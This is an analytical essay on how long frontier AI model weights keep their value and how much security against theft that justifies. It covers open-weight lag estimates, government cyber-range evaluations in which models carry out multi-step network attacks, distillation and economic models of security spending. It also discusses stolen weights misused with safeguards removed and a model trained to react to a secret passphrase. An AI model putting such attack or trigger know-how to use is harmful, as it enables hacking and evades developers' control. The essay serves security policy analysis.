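In October 2025, Epoch AI reported that open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Individual lags varied more widely. DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

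Epoch AI repeated the analysis for January 1 to May 28, 2026, and found that open-weight models were four months behind. For each day, it identified the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. To test significance, it redrew the benchmark scores at random many times and refitted the index each time. It treated the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of these trials.

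This rule is lenient. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. The change from three months to four is smaller than that, so it is weak evidence that open-weight models have fallen further behind.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated a six-month lag for a single open-weight model. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on June 16, 2026, was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time and performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers and reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly. It tested the closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off to reduce the effect of refusals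 on their scores.

### Cyber capability

The main source on the lag in hacking ability is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. It estimates that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025.

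AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 separate tasks in areas such as finding and exploiting software flaws, attacking websites and breaking cryptography. AISI graded them by the experience a person would need: 18 suited someone technical with little security background, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and 8 an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at a task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

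For the second kind of test, AISI built simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, in which a model has to carry out a whole attack alone. One of these, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then stalled and finished about where Opus 4.5 had, which put it just under seven months behind. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not at the cyber frontier even at release.

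AISI gives less weight to the ranges because it has far fewer of them than separate tasks. The ranges also had no defenders or security tools. AISI thinks it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, since it made no special effort to get their best performance.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full 100-million-token run cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. AISI ran the open-weight models through other companies, so it may have paid different prices for them.

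Two other groups got similar results. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be close to Opus 4.6 in cyber ability, which implies a lag of four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) used a cyber version of Epoch AI's index. The top open-weight model by then, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier.

| Source | What it measured | Lag in months |
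|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General index, average for January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 |
| Epoch AI | General index, average for January to May 2026 | 4 (6 under the stricter rule) |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, general | 6 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, Epoch AI's general index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general, on release day | 2 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyber | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, separate cyber tasks | 4 to 5 |
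| AISI | GLM-5.2, simulated network | Just under 7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 |

The latest results partly test scaling01's forecast. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the cyber gap has "broadly held". On three new cyber ranges with stronger defences, Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights five months after Mythos 5 came out and seven months after Mythos Preview. If Kimi K3.1 Pro also matches Mythos Preview in general, which these ranges can't establish, open-weight models caught up in seven months, rather than the nine to eleven scaling01 expected.

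### Why the figures differ

Across 17 benchmarks, open-weight models in the spring of 2026 were roughly four to six months behind on the public ones, which developers can train for, but eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. CAISI's results for individual tests fit this pattern. On SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent, against 81 for GPT-5.5 and 87 for Claude Opus 4.8. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent, against 78 for GPT-5.5 and 61 for Opus 4.8.

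Developers' own figures need the same caution. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found the model significantly weaker than even Opus 4.6 on an unpublished software test. In August, Z.ai's tests put GLM-5.3 ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two months later, Epoch AI estimated that the same model was half a year behind.

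The choice of index matters nearly as much. Kimi K3 was only about a month and a half behind on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, compared with the roughly five months that scaling01 got from Epoch AI's index. Scaling01 argues that the Intelligence Index gives 58 percent of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems and doesn't account for how hard each benchmark is, so it measures everyday usefulness. That seems a fair criticism if the question is who has the most capable model, but a developer worried about losing customers might reasonably care more about everyday usefulness. On that measure, the developer has much less time before open-weight models catch up.

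The lag also varies with the kind of work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models were about seven months behind at reasoning from photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Long tasks also seem to be harder for them. GLM-5.2 trailed by four months on AISI's separate tasks and by nearly seven on the simulated network, although AISI couldn't tell whether it stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

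All these studies date a closed model from its release, but the developer has it earlier. Anthropic's staff were using a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the launch. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, note that OpenAI released GPT-4 218 days after it finished training the model. They estimate a delay of 114 days between the end of Mythos's training and the release of Fable 5. Open models' lag would be months longer if counted from the end of the closed model's training. This doesn't affect sales, since nobody can buy an unreleased model, but it matters a good deal to a thief who could take one.

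The gap opens and closes in cycles. Cloutier and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis divide the history of language models into three eras, each measured by different benchmarks. A leading developer starts an era with a new method, and the others work out what it did and catch up. OpenAI's o1-preview began the reasoning era in September 2024, and DeepSeek matched it 8.5 months later. Claude Opus 4.5 began the era of agents in November 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed it after 4.8 months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that open-weight models take half as long to catch up in each new era as in the one before.

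The catch-up seems to be getting faster, but three eras are very few to judge from, and the halving depends on which model starts the third one. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and open-weight models took six months to pass it. The frontier has also moved on by the time open-weight models catch up with the first model of an era. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes what may be the start of another gap. Zero Energy is a better defended network, and AISI planted no way into it. Both GPT-6 models broke into it in every completed run, but GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

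### How much followers learn from leaders

In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Z.ai, two of the main Chinese developers, combined. Yet companies with so much less are only months behind. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers three explanations: they may invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or learn from the leaders' models through distillation. Epoch AI doubts that inventing better methods explains much, because testing new ideas also takes a lot of computing power and the richest companies can hire the best researchers.

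A follower can train its model on a closed model's answers, and can also have the closed model grade its model's attempts. Distillation in the strict sense is more efficient, because the student model learns from the probabilities the teacher model assigns to every possible next token. This normally requires access to the teacher's internals, so customers of a closed service usually have only its text to work with.

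The evidence on how much distillation helps is patchy. DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Matching their performance through ordinary training would have taken several times more computing power on a science benchmark, and orders of magnitude more on a mathematics benchmark. The gains across a broad range of abilities are probably smaller. The open-weight model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size using a sixth as much training data, but distillation was only one part of how it was trained. Distillation doesn't require much text. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

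Distillation works less well as the student gets smaller. R1 scored 71.5 percent on the GPQA Diamond science test, while a Qwen student distilled from it scored 62 percent with 32 billion parameters and another scored 34 percent with 1.5 billion. Students may also do well on the benchmarks their makers targeted and worse on other tasks. To reason well across many kinds of task, a model usually also needs large-scale training by trial and error, and the follower has to pay for that training. Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes up for a good part of a tenfold disadvantage in computing power, but not all of it.

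Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, and the American security agencies' warning covered six firms. These allegations are little guide to how much the companies gained from distillation. scaling01 tried to detect its effect by looking at when Chinese models began to improve faster than American ones on Artificial Analysis' index, which was about August to October 2025. But followers may improve faster because someone has already shown them what works, and scaling01 also considers the estimate weak.

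Copying ideas takes time as well. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, with limited public information. Even a company that understood a new model perfectly on release day would need perhaps three months to train its own. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro only 64 days after Fable 5.1 came out, so it can't have copied that model from scratch. It must have done much of the work before Fable 5.1's release, perhaps with help from earlier Claude models.

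If followers rely on leaders, the lag depends partly on how well leaders protect their models. This makes premise 1 somewhat circular, since weak protection by a developer and its peers may be the reason rivals are only months behind. Stronger protection could lengthen the lag and so make the weights worth guarding for longer.

Securing the weights does not prevent distillation. To do that, a developer has to detect and ban the accounts involved, show customers less of the model's reasoning, or offer its best model only to selected customers, the last of which reduces sales. If these measures worked, stealing the weights would become more attractive.

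The lag also depends on a handful of companies continuing to publish their weights. Meta championed open weights in 2024 but has since moved towards closed models, while the Chinese company Baidu moved towards open ones after DeepSeek's success. Epoch AI saw signs in April 2026 that Alibaba was leaning towards closed releases. Z.ai at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3. According to Raschka, the best American open-weight model in early December, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, nearly twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Without the Chinese releases, the lag on that index would have been roughly six months instead of three.

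### Prices and sales

Anyone with the right hardware can sell access to an open-weight model, which keeps prices low. GLM-5.2 cost $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens at launch, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026). It used 43,000 output tokens on a typical task, up from 26,000 for the previous version, but at about 46 cents a task it was still the cheapest model at its level. Customers might also switch because they can run an open-weight model on their own machines without sending data to its developer, adapt it to their needs, and rely on nobody changing or withdrawing it.

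Many customers are switching to open-weight models. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, an American company that runs these models for its customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, twice the volume of OpenAI's service for software developers at the end of March. The comparison favors Fireworks because its figure is from months later, and a token from an open-weight model usually brings in less money. Chinese models are also among the most popular on OpenRouter, but Epoch AI points out that most people who use Claude probably don't access it through OpenRouter.

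Customers have nevertheless kept paying for the best closed models. Anthropic added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue between May 2025, when it made its coding agent Claude Code generally available, and August 2026. For most of that time, open-weight models were only three to six months behind. Cloutier and colleagues acknowledge the fear that nearly equal open models will turn AI into a commodity and destroy the leading developers' profit margins, but this had not happened by August 2026. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 in their tests, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work.

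They attribute this preference partly to the products Anthropic has built around the model and partly to the limits of benchmarks. What customers pay for those products isn't part of V, the value of exclusivity. But if Fable is better at real work in ways that benchmarks miss, the wait for a free model that truly matches it is longer than the measured lag, and V lasts longer.

Open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months, so they match a typical frontier version after it has lost more than half its market share on OpenRouter. These free equivalents limit what the developer can still charge for it, but newer models, some of them open-weight, have usually caused most of its decline by then.

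## How much protection a short-lived asset justifies

Premise 2 of the argument ties a developer's security spending to its own losses. Economists have a standard model of how much spending a given loss justifies. Under that model, the speed of depreciation matters a lot to the budget for guarding a single AI model, but it may not matter at all for a company that releases one after another.

### The Gordon–Loeb model

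Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, considered a firm deciding how much extra to spend on guarding one set of information. This could be a customer list, a strategic plan or a file of weights. Three numbers describe the firm's position:

- t, the probability that somebody attacks
- v, the vulnerability, meaning the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra
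- λ, the money the firm loses if an attack succeeds

Multiplying all three gives the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb combine the first and third into L = tλ, so the expected loss is vL. Spending z on security lowers the probability that an attack succeeds from v to S(z, v), and the firm gains

net benefit = (v − S(z, v)) × L − z

If more spending on security always helps, but each dollar helps less than the one before, a firm should stop spending when one more dollar would reduce its expected loss by one dollar.

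The best amount to spend depends on the shape of S. Gordon and Loeb solved the problem for two broad classes of breach function, S = v/(αz + 1)^β and S = v^(αz + 1), where α and β measure how productive the spending is. In both classes, the best amount never exceeds 1/e (about 37 percent) of the expected loss.

The second class shows where this number comes from. We can rewrite it as S = v·e^(−kz), which means that each dollar removes the same proportion of whatever risk remains. The first dollar then saves m = kvL dollars of expected loss. If m is less than 1, security doesn't pay and the firm should spend nothing. Otherwise the best spend, as a share of the expected loss, is

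ln(m) / m

This share is small when m is barely above 1, because protection is hardly worth buying, and when m is very large, because a little money removes nearly all the risk. It peaks at m = e (about 2.72), where a firm spends 1/e, or about 37 percent, of its expected loss and is left with about 37 percent of the original risk.

In the first class, the maximum share is (β/(β + 1))^(β + 1), which is 25 percent when β is 1 and approaches 37 percent as β grows. So even within the model, 37 percent is an upper limit and most firms should spend less. The limit is also a share of the expected loss, which Gordon and Loeb think is typically about a tenth of the potential losses that security vendors often quote.

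More surprisingly, greater vulnerability doesn't always justify more spending. In the second class, protecting something very exposed costs so much that the firm may do better to spend nothing. In one of the paper's examples, with L at $400,000, the firm should spend nothing if v is below about 10 percent or above about 70 percent.

This could support Muffett's view that guarding weights against states is pointless, but only if model weights belong in the second class, and there is no good reason to think they do. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report in which two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3, so their vulnerability to a skilled state team is presumably high. In the first class, the best level of spending keeps rising even when vulnerability is high.

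### Exceptions to the 37 percent ceiling

The ceiling does not hold for every breach function that meets Gordon and Loeb's assumptions, a question they had left open. People sometimes treat it as a general law anyway. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), for example, applies it to the control of AI agents and describes any programme that spends more as over-insuring.

Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, constructed a counterexample by supposing that a finite sum b buys perfect security:

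S = v(1 − z/b)^k while z is below b, and S = 0 from there on

With k just above 2, the best spend can come close to 50 percent of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb had ruled out perfect security, so Willemson then changed the tail of the curve to approach zero without reaching it, and the result still holds. Relaxing the condition that the second derivative of S be continuous allows k to fall towards 1, and the best spend can then approach 100 percent of the expected loss. At that extreme, each dollar removes nearly as much risk as the last until none remains, so the firm has little reason to stop halfway. Willemson also credits Kjell Hausken with earlier counterexamples that depart further from the original assumptions. In some of them, the first dollars reduce risk only a little and later ones reduce it more.

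The ceiling does hold for a large class of cases. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (Lelarge, 2012) proves that it applies whenever S is log-convex in spending, meaning that each extra dollar removes no larger a proportion of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. Independent layers of defence produce roughly this pattern, because an attacker's chance of getting past all of them is the product of the chances of getting past each one, and a sensible firm buys the best-value layers first. RAND's higher security levels rely on such layers.

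But a thief needs only one of the 38 attack routes that RAND listed, so blocking half of them may hardly slow a state attacker. If protection starts to work only when it is nearly complete, a developer should buy either all of it or none, and spending almost as much as the expected loss on full protection could make sense.

Attackers also respond to what defenders do, which Gordon and Loeb left out. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who weighs costs against gains. The defender's best investment can then jump between "all in" and nothing as the initial vulnerability changes, and it can be as high as the full potential loss. The Gordon–Loeb figure is too low over broad ranges of vulnerability, presumably because enough protection can deter the attacker.

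Gordon and Loeb also assume that the firm already has basic security in place, so even a small extra sum reduces the risk. If new protection has a fixed entry cost F, the best total spend rises by F/vL as a share of the expected loss, and if F is large enough, the firm should buy none. An isolated network and a shielded building both have entry costs of this kind. The 37 percent ceiling is therefore a reasonable guide to small improvements in a developer's existing security, but not to the decision whether to build an SL5 data centre.

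### The arithmetic for one model

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model's exclusive profit, the part that depends on nobody else having the weights, starts at $500 million a month and halves every H months. Adding up all the profit still to come on release day gives

V = $500 million × H / ln 2

or about $721 million times H. The model is worth $4.3 billion if its profit halves every 6 months and $17.3 billion if it halves every 24 months.

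Suppose also that a theft would cost the owner 10 percent of this value, and that each model generation has a 20 percent chance of being stolen (t and v combined). The expected loss is then about $87 million for the short-lived model and $346 million for the long-lived one. The ceilings on spending are $32 million and $127 million. The short-lived model justifies a quarter as much protection, as the argument from short commercial life implies.

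A half-life of six months is realistic, since it falls within the range Zhang and colleagues estimated for a version's revenue. The profit figure equals Sevilla and colleagues' estimate of OpenAI's gross profit in late 2025, about $2 billion in four months, though only part of that profit depended on exclusivity. Leading developers have grown a lot since then. Every figure in the example rises in proportion to profit, so a developer earning ten times as much could justify up to ten times the protection.

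The 10 percent figure is much harder to defend. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal to scramble how weights are laid out in a chip's memory, assumes that a theft eliminates the provider's competitive advantage, which would make the expected losses ten times larger. If the thief is a spy agency that never sells anything, the losses could be close to zero. Our uncertainty about this number matters far more than the fourfold difference between the two half-lives.

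### The arithmetic for a series

A developer doesn't sell one model and then close. Suppose that a successor arrives after each half-life, again starting at $500 million a month, while the older models' profits continue to shrink. Over five years, the developer with the 6-month half-life releases 10 generations and the one with the 24-month half-life releases 2.5. Their total expected losses are

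10 × $87 million ≈ 2.5 × $346 million ≈ $866 million

and the ceiling is $318 million for both. Each short-lived model is worth a quarter as much, but there are four times as many of them. Once we include what older models still earn, both developers collect an average of about $721 million a month in exclusive profit, and theft threatens the same share of it.

If a developer's protection outlasts one model, the developer should consider the whole series when deciding how much to spend on it. Guarded buildings, vetted staff and a restricted interface to the weights protect whichever model is currently in use. Gordon and Loeb suggest that a firm can bundle its assets and treat them as one, though they did not model a single investment that protects several sets of information with related risks.

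Bundling several models under the same protection justifies spending much more on security in total. Suppose the breach function belongs to the first class with β equal to 1, and that $20 million of security halves the chance of theft, $40 million cuts it to a third, and so on. A developer protecting only one short-lived model should spend about $22 million, which lowers the chance of theft from 20 percent to just under 10 percent. If the same protection will cover all ten models, the developer should spend about $112 million, which lowers the chance to 3 percent for each. Buying the weaker protection separately for every model would cost $216 million, almost twice as much.

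The best shared budget is also $112 million with the 24-month half-life, but that developer would have spent $63 million if it had considered one model at a time. The value of a single set of weights is therefore the wrong basis for a security budget, and the resulting error is largest for the developer with short-lived models.

Protection also wears out as attackers find new flaws, and guards have to be paid every month. *'Context, Content, Process' Approach to Align Information Security Investments* (2015) notes that the Gordon–Loeb model covers a one-time investment in a single asset and doesn't address the depreciation of security. If a developer had to replace all of its protection with every release, it would gain nothing from sharing protection across releases. Real security combines buildings that last for decades with software that needs constant repair.

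Short product lives can still reduce expected losses somewhat across a series of models if the thief is slow. Suppose a stolen copy takes three months to start costing the owner sales. By then the model with the 6-month half-life has only 71 percent of its value left, compared with 92 percent for the other. The five-year expected losses become $612 million and $794 million, a much smaller difference than fourfold.

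The example also assumes that each model starts out earning the same monthly profit for both developers. If the rivals who shorten a model's life also cut its starting profit to $250 million a month, the expected loss over five years falls by half. The developer then has less reason to pay for security because its whole business earns less, however quickly it replaces its models.

### One-off theft and lasting intrusion

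If each generation has a 20 percent chance of being stolen, the developer that releases generations more often suffers more thefts per year on average. This assumption is plausible if attackers target every release, but wrong if break-ins happen at a fixed yearly rate regardless of the number of releases.

Suppose each developer has a 20 percent chance per year of a one-off theft, in which the thief takes the newest model on its release day and never gets back in. Each developer should then expect one theft in five years. That theft would cost $433 million if models have a 6-month half-life and $1.73 billion if they have a 24-month half-life, so the shorter half-life again cuts the loss by the full factor of four.

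The difference between the two half-lives disappears again if the intruder stays. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a state has access to the developer's network for all five years and copies every model as it appears. The exclusive profit from all these models is $43 billion with either half-life. The intruder would cost the developer 10 percent of that, so the expected loss is $866 million, as before.

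| Situation | Expected loss (37 percent ceiling), 6-month half-life | Expected loss (37 percent ceiling), 24-month half-life |
|---|---|---|
| One model, 20 percent chance of theft | $87 million ($32 million) | $346 million ($127 million) |
| Five years of models, 20 percent chance for each | $866 million ($318 million) | $866 million ($318 million) |
| Five years of models, 20 percent chance of an intruder who takes them all | $866 million ($318 million) | $866 million ($318 million) |
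| Five years of models, 20 percent yearly chance of a one-off theft | $433 million ($159 million) | $1,731 million ($637 million) |

Shorter intrusions give results in between. An intruder who arrives on a release day and stays for D months costs the owner roughly

10 percent × $721 million × (H + D)

where H stands for the model stolen on arrival and D for the models released afterwards. A stay of two years would cost $2.2 billion with the 6-month half-life and $3.5 billion with the 24-month one. The developer with short-lived models loses 38 percent less, whereas in a one-off theft it would lose 75 percent less. The longer intruders tend to stay, the less the half-life matters.

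The attackers that SL5 should stop will probably stay in a developer's systems for a long time. Thiergart and colleagues describe operations with the equivalent of a thousand experts, who spend years and up to $1 billion on a target and use access that their state has built up over decades. A team that has spent years getting in is unlikely to leave after copying one model that will soon be out of date. Ladish also argues that most state attacks go undetected, because most of the targets listed in leaked records of the US National Security Agency (NSA) never appeared in public reports of hacking.

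But each theft could expose the intruder. RAND notes that the size of frontier models makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor. Ladish adds that hackers who exploit a previously unknown software flaw risk revealing it, and may have to spend millions of dollars to find another.

If an intruder risks discovery each time it copies a model, rather than each month it has access, frequent releases help the developer. Suppose the developer has a one in three chance of noticing each theft and expels the intruder when it does. The intruder then gets three models on average, which costs the developer $1.3 billion in total with the 6-month half-life and $5.2 billion with the other half-life.

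The original Gordon–Loeb model can't distinguish these cases, because everything in it happens at a single moment. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) extends it to attacks that come in clusters, but a long undetected intrusion is a different problem. Nobody knows how common such intrusions are at AI companies, because the successful ones go undetected. Short product lives offer some reassurance to a developer mainly worried about quick raids by criminals, but a developer worried about the most capable states should not rely on them.

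### Security that takes years to build

A supporter of the original argument could reasonably reply that the strongest protection takes years to build, and that a developer can spread its cost only over the models that exist once the protection is ready. A developer deciding today would therefore be spending money to protect models that nobody has designed yet and that may never be profitable.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes security improvements that companies could make fairly quickly from those that would probably take years, such as securing facilities and hardware supply chains. Thiergart and colleagues devote their draft standard to the slow ones. They point out that chip makers need years to develop security features, so an AI company has to approach them during chip design. Their task force wants SL5 to be possible by 2028 or 2029. In May 2025, Thiergart had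 given a target of three years.

If protection takes three years to build, a model with a 6-month half-life will go through six half-lives before it is ready, leaving only $68 million of the original $4.3 billion to protect. A model with a 24-month half-life will still have $6.1 billion left. The short-lived model can't come close to justifying the project, but the long-lived one might contribute a good deal toward justifying it.

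Future models can still justify protection, but they justify spending less on it. Suppose the protection will cover five years of models, starting three years from now. The expected loss is $866 million, valued at the start of those five years. Discounting it by 15 percent a year for the wait reduces it to about $570 million. If the developer has only a 50 percent chance of still being at the frontier, it falls to $285 million. Together, these adjustments lower the ceiling on spending from the earlier $318 million for a series to $105 million, which is still more than three times the ceiling for a single short-lived model. The $105 million ceiling is the same for both half-lives.

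Short product lives can still matter, however, because they affect a developer's chance of survival. A developer can fall behind at each release. If it has a 10 percent chance of dropping out of contention each time, its chance of lasting three years is 85 percent with a release every 24 months, but only 53 percent with a release every 6 months. Zhang and colleagues found that a developer's lead shrinks by 39 to 50 percent a year, which suggests that this danger is real. It is probably the best reason to think that rapid turnover weakens the incentive to invest in security that is slow and expensive to build, although it applies less to a company with enough money to survive a few bad releases.

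The value of future weights could rise or fall. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers what would happen if developers stopped increasing the computing power they used for training and instead increased the power they used to run their models a hundredfold. A thief would then save only the cost of training an equivalent model, which was falling about fourfold a year, and would still have to pay the high running costs. Developers might finish building expensive protection just as the weights became less worth stealing.

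Thiergart and colleagues, by contrast, expect that as AI approaches full automation of AI research, frontier models will derive more of their economic value from research inside the company than from sales to customers. Such a model could be extremely valuable before it was sold to anyone. Its commercial half-life would be a poor measure of what the developer stood to lose from theft, because a stolen copy could help a rival build the next generation.

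One response to this uncertainty is to do early only the work that can't wait. Nevo recommends that the United States develop the tools for SL5 now without necessarily deploying all of them. Under a similar plan from Thiergart's task force, developers would do the slow work in advance so that they could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a security programme costs $200 million, and the developer must spend $50 million early but can put off the other $150 million until it knows whether it is still at the frontier. If it has a 50 percent chance of still being there, the expected cost falls from $200 million to $125 million, and it wastes at most $50 million. Nevo's proposal for small pilot facilities follows the same reasoning. They could serve as emergency shelters for models that turn out, after training, to need strong protection.

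Even so, full SL5 security is far too expensive for the developer in this example. Nevo expects it to cost tens of billions of dollars, while the developer's expected loss from theft over five years is under $1 billion. Part of that cost is for data centres, which the developer would need anyway, and a company with ten times the profit would have ten times as much at stake. But if a theft costs the owner only a tenth of its exclusive profit, SL5 is a bad purchase with either half-life. The amount the owner would lose from a theft limits its incentive much more than the speed of depreciation does.

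### Harm to other people

All these calculations count only the owner's losses. Gordon and Loeb say that they leave out externalities, the costs that one party's decisions impose on others, and that their model isn't meant for national assets or catastrophic losses. The model treats a small chance of a huge loss as equivalent to a sure loss of the same expected size, which few people would accept when the huge loss is a catastrophe. Someone who puts more weight on avoiding the worst outcomes should spend more than the model's optimum.

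A later version, in *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), accounts for ordinary harm to outsiders. It adds the cost to other organisations and individuals, L_E, to the firm's private cost, L_P, and uses the total to determine the best level of spending for society. Suppose that a theft in the five-year example would do ten times as much harm to outsiders as to the owner. The total expected loss is then $9.5 billion, and the spending ceiling rises from $318 million to $3.5 billion. A developer that considers only its own losses would stop at less than a tenth of what society could justify.

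The half-life in the example measures how quickly profit from a model declines. Harm to outsiders may fade more slowly as the model ages, or hardly at all, so although the half-life cancels out when calculating the owner's losses, it may not cancel out for outsiders' losses.

Courts could make a developer pay for some of this harm, which would bring the amount it chooses to spend on security closer to what is best for society. *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance* uses legal cases to assess how much security failures cost others and how much of that cost the law makes firms bear. It also extends the Gordon–Loeb model to diverted attacks, in which a thief who meets strong defences moves on to another target. If a thief who can't steal one AI company's model steals an equally good one from another company, the first company's defences have protected its profits but done little for the public.

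Lelarge studied a related problem in networks of computers that can infect one another. Each owner who invests in security also protects everyone else but gets no payment for it, so in Lelarge's model owners always invest too little. In some cases, protection becomes more worthwhile for each owner as others adopt it. Owners can then get stuck with low security, even though all would be better off if they all invested.

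AI developers may be in much the same position. A company's exclusive profit depends on nobody else having an equally good model. If a thief publishes a rival's stolen weights, the company loses part of that profit, however well it has guarded its own weights. The less it trusts its rivals' security, the less it gains from paying for better security itself.

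## What a thief gains, and for how long

A thief decides whether to steal a set of weights by what it could do with them that it couldn't do otherwise. Let g be the monthly benefit of using the stolen model instead of the thief's best alternative, which might be its own model, a free download or a paid account. Let G be the number of months until the alternative is just as good, and K the value of anything the thief keeps after that. The weights are then worth roughly

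W = g × G + K

to the thief. W can move separately from V, the owner's value of exclusivity. When a better closed model comes out, customers leave the old one and V falls. W stays the same unless the thief can use the new model for the same purpose, and a thief who wants to hack or build weapons probably can't, because the developer monitors its customers. A free model of equal ability reduces both V and W.

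In an interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo thought that whether the next generation of models limits the value of stolen weights depends on the thief's purpose. A successor reduces their value to a country competing for economic progress, although the theft might still put that country years ahead of where it would have been. It doesn't matter to someone who wants to do "something terrible" with a model that is already capable of it. The distinction holds, but a lead of years looks too long for a released model now that free equivalents follow within months.

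### The possible gains

One motive Banerjee lists for stealing weights is to sell them to another government. Banerjee's doubts about the price rest partly on the claims that a thief can't make money from a public service and learns little about how the developer trained the model. Neither matters much if the buyer wants only to use the model. The short open-weight lag is a stronger reason for doubt, because the resale value disappears within about four to seven months of the model's release, and the thief has to complete both the theft and the sale in that time.

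A thief who runs a rival service has even less time. If the stolen model was unreleased, the service might briefly be the best on the market, but Banerjee expects the owner to respond by releasing its own best model and serving it more cheaply. The thief would also risk exposure, because a developer can train a model to react distinctively to a secret passphrase and then try the passphrase on any service it suspects.

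This is convincing for Russia, which lacks the chips, but less so for China, whose companies already sell good models cheaply. They wouldn't have to offer the stolen model. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, by Covino and Delaney in The Cipher Brief, describes a "take and transfer" approach, in which Chinese developers distil a stolen model into smaller, cheaper ones of their own. A company with the weights could use the more efficient form of distillation, which needs the model's internal probabilities, and nobody could stop it by closing its account. It would have to finish a training run first, but the gain would then last as long as its later models built on the result.

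Misusing a model with its safeguards removed is a more durable motive for theft. The thief loses the advantage once a free model can do the same job, but the effects of the misuse can last much longer. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, hackers whom investigators linked to Russian intelligence had about 14 months of undetected access to their victims' networks. A state that used a stolen model to break into foreign networks could keep its access long after free models had caught up, so K would be large even if G was short.

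A stolen model could also speed up the thief's own AI research. Suppose research goes m times as fast with the stolen model as with the thief's best alternative. Over G months, the thief gains

(m − 1) × G

extra months of progress. Banerjee imagines a future OpenAI model that makes research five times as fast. Six months with it would be worth 24 extra months of progress, but if the model made research only 1.2 times as fast, the gain would be about five weeks. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought that such gains were perhaps noticeable but not "game-changing", and expected this to change within a few years. A thief with few chips would get less than the full speed-up, because it could run fewer copies of the model and fewer experiments. But whatever it did discover would remain useful after the stolen model was obsolete.

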